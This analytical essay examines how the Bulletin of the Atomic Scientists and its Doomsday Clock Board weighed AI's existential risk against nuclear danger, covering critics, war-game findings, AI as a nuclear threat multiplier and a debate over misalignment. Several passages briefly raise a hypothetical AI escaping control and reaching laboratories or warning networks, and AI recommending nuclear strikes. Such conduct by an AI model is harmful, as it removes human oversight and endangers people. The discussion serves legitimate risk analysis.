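In February 2024 the Bulletin published an objection by Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack that avoids much of this quarrel (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024, newsletter). In the summary posted by Stanford FSI, they describe AI-powered disinformation, polarizing algorithms and mass-produced synthetic media as already setting off chains of disruption across society. They expect the danger to build up through uncertain and complex effects on global systems, much as a nuclear winter, the comparison discussed earlier, would follow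 from the smoke of burning cities. On this account, today's harms may be an early part of a global danger, so attending to them also means attending to the future. A collapse of global systems could be an existential threat in the Bulletin's wide sense.

Goudarzi sounded more neutral by December 2025. Introducing a group of magazine articles that month, she reported, without taking a side, that some people expected human-level AI soon, while others thought current methods could not achieve it and that the hype distracted from immediate harms.

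### Humans as the greater danger

Moran Cerf is a neuroscientist at Columbia's business school who works on nuclear decisions. Adam Waytz, a management professor at Northwestern, had consulted for Google on its chatbot Bard, as the note on contributors disclosed. They called the warnings about AI a "red herring," but they thought many of the fears were well founded and said AI could become an imminent danger. They objected that people already do most of what the warnings predict, and said AI could help people do less of it.

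Cerf and Waytz cited a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, which found that false stories traveled further than true ones because humans, more than bots, chose to share them. They argued that researchers who found racial bias in an algorithm that scored patients' health risks could easily correct it, which is rarely possible with a biased manager. They attributed 98 percent of American road accidents to human error, and cited an estimate that self-driving cars could cut the figure by 76 percent. Cerf and Waytz wrote that people ask whether AI is perfect at a task when they should ask whether it is better than humans.

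This is the right standard for driving because crashes are frequent enough to count, most are survivable, and engineers can learn from each one. If machines crash much less often than human drivers, switching to them saves lives even though some passengers will still die.

A lower error rate is much less informative about rare failures that nobody can undo. A system can make fewer mistakes on average and still make worse ones, and a short record without a catastrophe is little evidence about an event that might happen once in a thousand years. Copies of the same system may also fail together. Suppose that each of two officers mistakes a false missile alarm for a real attack once in 100 alarms, and that a launch requires both to agree. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 alarms. Two copies of an AI system might each err only once in 1,000 alarms, but if they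 always err together, the pair will fail ten times as often as the officers. Real officers share some of their errors too, so the actual difference could be smaller or even reversed, and individual error rates aren't enough to determine which pair is safer.

Their standard applies even less to loss of control. An error rate measures how often a system fails at the task people gave it. Torres was worried about a system that succeeds at something else, and no human driver's or doctor's record would be the right comparison for that. Human failings don't cancel this danger either, since humans would build the system, perhaps in a hurry.

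Cerf and Waytz's own extinction-level example was nuclear war. They reported that senior leaders in war games showed an "alarming tendency" to start catastrophic attacks, whereas AI made better choices in nearly every scenario they had explored, often the same choices people made after reconsidering. They gave no figures. According to Jacobin's *Thermonuclear Slop and the Return of the Bomb* (2026), researchers at King's College London have since found that AI recommended nuclear strikes in 95 percent of cases in war simulations. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines generally choose better than people, though by Cerf and Waytz's own standard it should be compared with what human players did in the same games. Results probably depend heavily on which system is playing and its instructions.

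*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 essay from AI Frontiers, makes a narrower and more convincing version of the claim. It argues that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon but is making it more likely that humans will. This drops the question of whether people or machines are worse, because if AI raises the odds that a frightened leader orders a launch, the danger comes from both.

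### What AI's record in 2026 changes

Geist wrote in the 2015 review that researchers had struggled to build machines showing "much evidence of intelligence at all," and that neural networks had yet to show the sort of reasoning older programs like EURISKO did. Goudarzi wrote in the May 2023 article that language models "aren't very good at innovating." In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported. The conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. AI has since settled other famous open problems.

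The argument that superintelligence is far off because machines can't reason or come up with anything new no longer holds. Goudarzi may have described the chatbots of 2023 fairly, but how they worked turned out to be a poor guide to what their successors could do. Geist's case is weaker too, because the limits he described, though real theorems, evidently did not stop AI from finding a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 80 years.

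His argument about experiments still holds. A person or an AI can check a proof without building anything, but a new drug or weapon has to work in the physical world. Solving old geometry problems also falls well short of an intelligence explosion, and it is not evidence about whether an AI's goals would stay fixed.

The dispute over understanding also continues. In early 2026 a commentary in Nature claimed that language models already amounted to AGI. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replied that this conclusion relied on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Philosophers may never agree about functionalism, but that matters rather little for the extinction argument, because a pathogen designed by a machine would be just as dangerous if the machine didn't understand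 it.

The distraction argument has lasted longer than the doubts about capability that once accompanied it. In a television interview, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic said humanity might be gone in five years. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) replied in September, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, that AI was already doing harm and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, added that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. That criticism is fair but incomplete, since several skeptics' predictions have done badly too. In November, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, still distinguished AI safety from AI doom. A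 better theorem-prover doesn't refute what any of them say about distraction, because the harms they want people to notice have not gone away.

More capable AI both strengthens and weakens Cerf and Waytz's argument. It makes machines more useful as advisers but also more dangerous if their aims are wrong, and the danger matters more to the question of extinction.

Some skepticism about extinction does not depend on AI being weak. Vermeer's article in Scientific American describes an attempt to work out how AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. Even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, because people are numerous and widely scattered. Vermeer did not rule extinction out, and a superintelligence might find a method that no human analyst has considered.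 But being able to prove theorems does not help an AI reach people in remote places, and anyone who expects extinction still has to explain how it would happen.

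## Where the editor and the Doomsday Clock stood

Mecklin published both people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the fear was silly, so his choice of articles is poor evidence of what he believed. Two answers he gave, two and a half years apart, are better evidence. In the first, from CJR's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023), the interview from the week after the extinction statement, he said the recent warnings "will be useful if they influence governments" to take AI's downsides seriously and start designing rules for it. This is a view about what the warnings might achieve, and even someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away could agree with it.

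The interviewer had suggested that Goudarzi's criticism of AI developers was inconsistent with the magazine's history, since its founders had also warned about their own invention. Mecklin replied that the Bulletin had always printed conflicting views. This answered the charge of inconsistency, but he did not address the comparison between the founders and AI developers. He could have added that the founders, unlike AI developers, were not selling the technology they warned about.

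He also had to say whether AI counted toward the Doomsday Clock in its own right or only through its links to nuclear weapons. He answered that the Science and Security Board had discussed the automation of weapons and command systems, as well as the "significant differences of opinion" among experts about whether and when AGI would arrive. He described AGI as the machine superintelligence that might threaten humanity, though many writers distinguish AGI from superintelligence. He did not give his own opinion on either topic the board had discussed, or say whether the discussions had affected the Clock.

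Mecklin gave the second answer in a December 2025 remark to Benedict about the magazine as a place for people who feared that superintelligence would kill everyone or turn them into pets.

Mecklin's two answers are mostly consistent. In both he was describing what other people thought, and an editor can publish worried people without sharing their worry. But he left the skeptics out of the later one, although by then he had published Geist, Goudarzi, and Cerf and Waytz. Perhaps this was only because Benedict had asked how he became interested in AI, not how he balanced the coverage. When he stated a belief of his own in that article, it was about nuclear danger. He called the present "the most dangerous time in the nuclear era, I believe."

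### Four Clock statements

Mecklin's name appears on the Clock statements as editor, but the Board decides the time, so the statements are not a guide to his opinions. Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who chairs the Board, described the process in early 2026 to Shapira, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He said that groups of experts write papers on each danger, everyone meets to discuss them, and the members agree on a time with "no math involved." Benedict conceded in the 2025 conversation that people sometimes make fun of the Clock. Mecklin defended it by saying that people at parties who don't recognize the Bulletin's name have all heard of the Doomsday Clock.

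In January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the Board moved the Clock from 100 to 90 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin's announcement, *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023), attributed the move largely to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Disruptive technologies were further down its list of concerns, and Corbett (2023) summarized the Board's complaint about them as the spread of disinformation.

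A year later the Clock stayed at 90 seconds, and AI had become the main subject of the Board's section on disruptive technologies. In *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the Board wrote that advances in systems like GPT-4 had led "some respected experts" to worry about existential risks. It called the point "highly contested" and immediately added the opposing argument that such risks are speculative and distract from what AI is doing now. The statement uses the word "existential" rather than "extinction."

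The Board itself argued that AI can do physical harm only through a link to devices that act on the physical world. It said that if somebody connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, the existential threat would come "from nuclear weapons, not AI." The Board accepted that "bad human decisions" to put AI in control of important physical systems could pose existential threats.

The point about devices is correct, but by the same logic an engineered plague would be a threat from the virus and not from the person or machine that designed it. The argument also assumes that people would be the ones to connect AI to the devices. Torres had worried about a system that would find its own way into laboratories and warning networks, in which case the only bad decision might be the decision to build it.

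Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, was blunter that February, in a clip that Shapira played for Holz. "We're not yet convinced that it's existential," she said. She said they were also not yet convinced that AI was more than a tool people still controlled. Nine months earlier she had co-written the Newsweek article that compared AI with the bomb.

In January 2025 the Board moved the Clock to 89 seconds. The Bulletin's press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025), named AI among the factors. The Board's concern with AI that year was mainly military. It pointed to AI targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East, and asked how far governments would let machines make decisions to kill, including with nuclear weapons. The release's full headline called this the closest the Clock had ever been "to human extinction," but Holz told Shapira that the Clock generally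 measures the end of civilization, after which "there may be human beings left" without electricity or functioning governments.

The 2026 statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, listed "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among apocalyptic dangers. The Board warned that AI could help design pathogens against which people have no defense, that it could flood public debate with falsehoods, and that the United States, Russia and China were building it into their militaries. The Board recommended that the three countries discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command. It didn't mention superintelligence, misalignment, or the debate over existential risk that it had described in 2024. It instead mentioned a public debate about AI's "potential risks," which it connected to the growing use of chatbots and their tendency to make things up.

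The Board does warn about speculative dangers. The same statement gives a prominent place to mirror life, which would consist of synthetic cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody has made such a cell, but the Board called mirror life a "potentially existential threat to all life on Earth" because immune systems and predators might be unable to stop it. Thirty-eight scientists from nine countries had published a detailed assessment of how the harm would happen and had agreed that mirror life should not be made, whereas AI researchers have no such agreement about superintelligence.

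It is hard to tell from the Clock's settings how much AI mattered, because each setting combines every danger the Board considers. The Clock stood at 90 seconds to midnight in 2023 and 2024, 89 in 2025, and 85 in 2026. It did not move in January 2024, after a year of intense public attention to AI, which suggests that AI alone was not enough to move it, but good news elsewhere might have offset AI's effect.

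### AI as a threat multiplier for nuclear war

Much of what the Board wrote treats AI as a threat multiplier, which requires no opinion on superintelligence.

In July 2023, the Bulletin published "Artificial escalation," a vivid version of this argument by Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which later funded the magazine's series on AI and power. "Artificial escalation" describes a short film set in 2032, when the United States and China have both put AI throughout their nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Both countries want better intelligence and more time to decide, but they lose control of events, and the film ends in catastrophe.

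Each government reasonably adopts AI because it would help and because its rival might get it first. But the time it saves may disappear once both have it. Suppose AI lets each country's analysts assess a warning five minutes faster, but also lets the other country prepare an attack ten minutes faster. Both now have five minutes less than before.

One country moves its missile launchers to protect them, and the other's AI flags the movement as a possible preparation for attack. That country raises its alert level, which the first country's AI reports as a threat. Both reports may be accurate. Officials are still in charge, but they have only minutes to decide and can see little beyond what the AI systems have selected. If one of them decides that waiting is more dangerous than firing, that official gives the order that starts the war.

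No machine in this sequence has a goal of its own, and a rule that only people may launch weapons would not prevent the sequence. AI Frontiers lists arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as ways AI could push people toward war. The Board made a similar point in 2026. It cited the head of US Strategic Command, who had said that a human would always make the final decision but that AI might become part of the systems advising that human. The Board thought relying too heavily on such systems could be a serious danger even if a human made the final decision.

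The argument lacks a way to estimate the odds. Nobody knows how often a crisis would pass through every step, and AI could interrupt the sequence by recognizing a false alarm that a tired officer would have believed. There was at least a reported scare in September 2026. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the tech world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to pay attention to a real one between nuclear powers.

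The Vatican meeting that Mecklin covered with François Diaz-Maurin that July came out of the same concern. The three-day meeting produced a declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which more than a dozen laureates signed in Rome on July 16. According to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), the participants wanted a treaty to prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. Militaries could dispute what counts as "reckless", since each will describe its own integration as careful.

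The meeting also went beyond nuclear command. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin reported that participants urged leaders to halt "dual arms races," in AI as well as nuclear weapons, and called on the public to mobilize before people lost control entirely. A slower AI race would also appeal to someone who mainly feared superintelligence. But the article reported what other people had said, so it is better evidence of what Mecklin considered worth covering than of what he believed.

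The Bulletin kept this approach after Mecklin left. In October 2026 it published an analysis by Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a specialist in technology and security. They began with an Anthropic researcher's resignation and his warning that people at AI companies believed superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They replied that superintelligence is not here yet, and that today's AI could cause a nuclear war by exploiting ordinary human weaknesses.

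Their evidence was a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and a nuclear strike that would end it sooner without further American troop deaths. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Others read that it would kill 2 million, twenty times as many, and 27.6 percent still preferred it. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't keep up with the number of victims.

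The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one of the two nuclear options rose to 40 percent, because the smaller strike looked moderate next to the larger one.

The experiment tested ordinary people, not presidents or AI systems, so it supports only the part of the argument about human judgment. That part is important because the participants had accurate casualty figures, which means that stopping an AI system from inventing facts would not fix the problem. An AI system that listed military options might also make a strike more attractive by including a worse option, even if it recommended nothing.

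Thinking of AI as a threat multiplier is a good way to get people who disagree about superintelligence to act together, but they still need to decide who is right. A treaty that kept AI out of nuclear command would do nothing about a dangerous system that a company built in its own data center.

### Should the Clock put rogue AI first?

A few weeks after the 2026 announcement, Shapira told Holz that the Board had its priorities wrong. He argued that the world has a proven way of surviving nuclear weapons, which is to muddle through each year and hope, but that nobody knew how to control superintelligence and losing control of it would be irreversible. He thought superintelligence was probably only a few years away. He also complained that the Board had never explicitly acknowledged misalignment.

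Holz rejected the idea that muddling through had worked. He said many people who had studied the Cold War would put the odds of surviving it at no better than even. He now saw an arms race among three countries instead of two, with no treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons after New START expired in February.

He disagreed much less about AI. He said the Board "certainly" discussed misalignment, which was one of the reasons it called AI a growing concern, even though "we may not explicitly list it." The Board didn't rank AI first, he said, because it mainly looks at what has happened over the past year and tries not to make predictions, and because there was a "cloud of uncertainty" around AI that didn't surround nuclear war. It treated the dangers equally, he said, "because they're all equally a concern."

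Shapira's numbers support his argument less than he suggested. He put the chance of nuclear war at one percent a year "or whatever," which comes to about 21 percent over the 24 years to 2050. That is close to the 20 percent he had given earlier for a nuclear war that killed at least half of humanity. He ranked AI first because he thought there was about a 50 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence by 2050. Holz's estimate was 10 or 20 percent, with large uncertainties. Anyone who accepts Holz's figure and Shapira's one percent has little reason to rank AI above nuclear war, unless losing control would be much deadlier.

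Shapira then described Holz's estimate as the chance of misaligned AI killing everybody. Holz didn't correct him, but he had said earlier he was "more fuzzy" about what would follow a loss of control and wouldn't claim that "we're all doomed." It is therefore unclear whether his 10 to 20 percent is an estimate of extinction risk.

But Shapira was right about the text. When he told Holz, the Board's chair, that nobody could tell from the statement how seriously Holz took misalignment, Holz said he would reread it. Officials can't act on a concern that the Board discusses in private and leaves out of its recommendations. The past-year rule doesn't explain the omission very well, since the Board included mirror life.

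### Three readings of the record

The Bulletin's magazine can be read as an open forum, though its Doomsday Clock statements cannot. Mecklin described the Bulletin that way in 2023, and the articles support that description. He published Geist's review and Torres's reply to Shermer, and in 2023 the Bengio interview appeared a few weeks after Cerf and Waytz had called warnings about AI a red herring. The 2024 Clock statement also gave both sides, but the Board has to agree on one time and a short list of recommendations, and by 2026 its statement no longer described the argument over existential risk. Even in an open forum, an editor decides what to commission, so openness doesn't rule out a preference.

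There is good evidence that the preference was for present dangers, especially nuclear ones. Mecklin's strongest statements in his own voice were about nuclear war, both to Benedict and in the Salon interview of June 2026. One of his last articles on AI was about its connection to nuclear weapons. Bronson wasn't convinced in 2024 that AI was existential, and the Board's AI recommendations two years later were about weapons and pathogens. But Mecklin published Torres twice when AI was a minor subject for the magazine and he could easily have ignored superintelligence. The Board also warned about mirror life, which was not a present danger. A preference for dangers with an agreed mechanism would explain the Board's choices better than a preference for present ones.

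The remaining possibility is that people at the Bulletin were becoming more worried about superintelligence. There is some evidence that the Board's members were. Holz said his estimate would probably have been different five years earlier, and that AI increasingly dominated the category of disruptive technologies. Jon Wolfsthal, another member, endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. The evidence for Mecklin is weak. His remark about pets doesn't show that his concern was growing, because it described how the coverage had begun, and he had been interested in AI since about 2006.

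The Board's statements moved in the opposite direction from Holz and Wolfsthal. In 2024 the Board openly discussed existential risk from AI, if only to call it contested. In 2026 it wrote about hallucinations, pathogens and nuclear command instead. Holz guessed that the Board would become more specific about AI's dangers over time. The first test of that guess will be the 2027 statement, which should come in January, when the Board normally sets the Clock.
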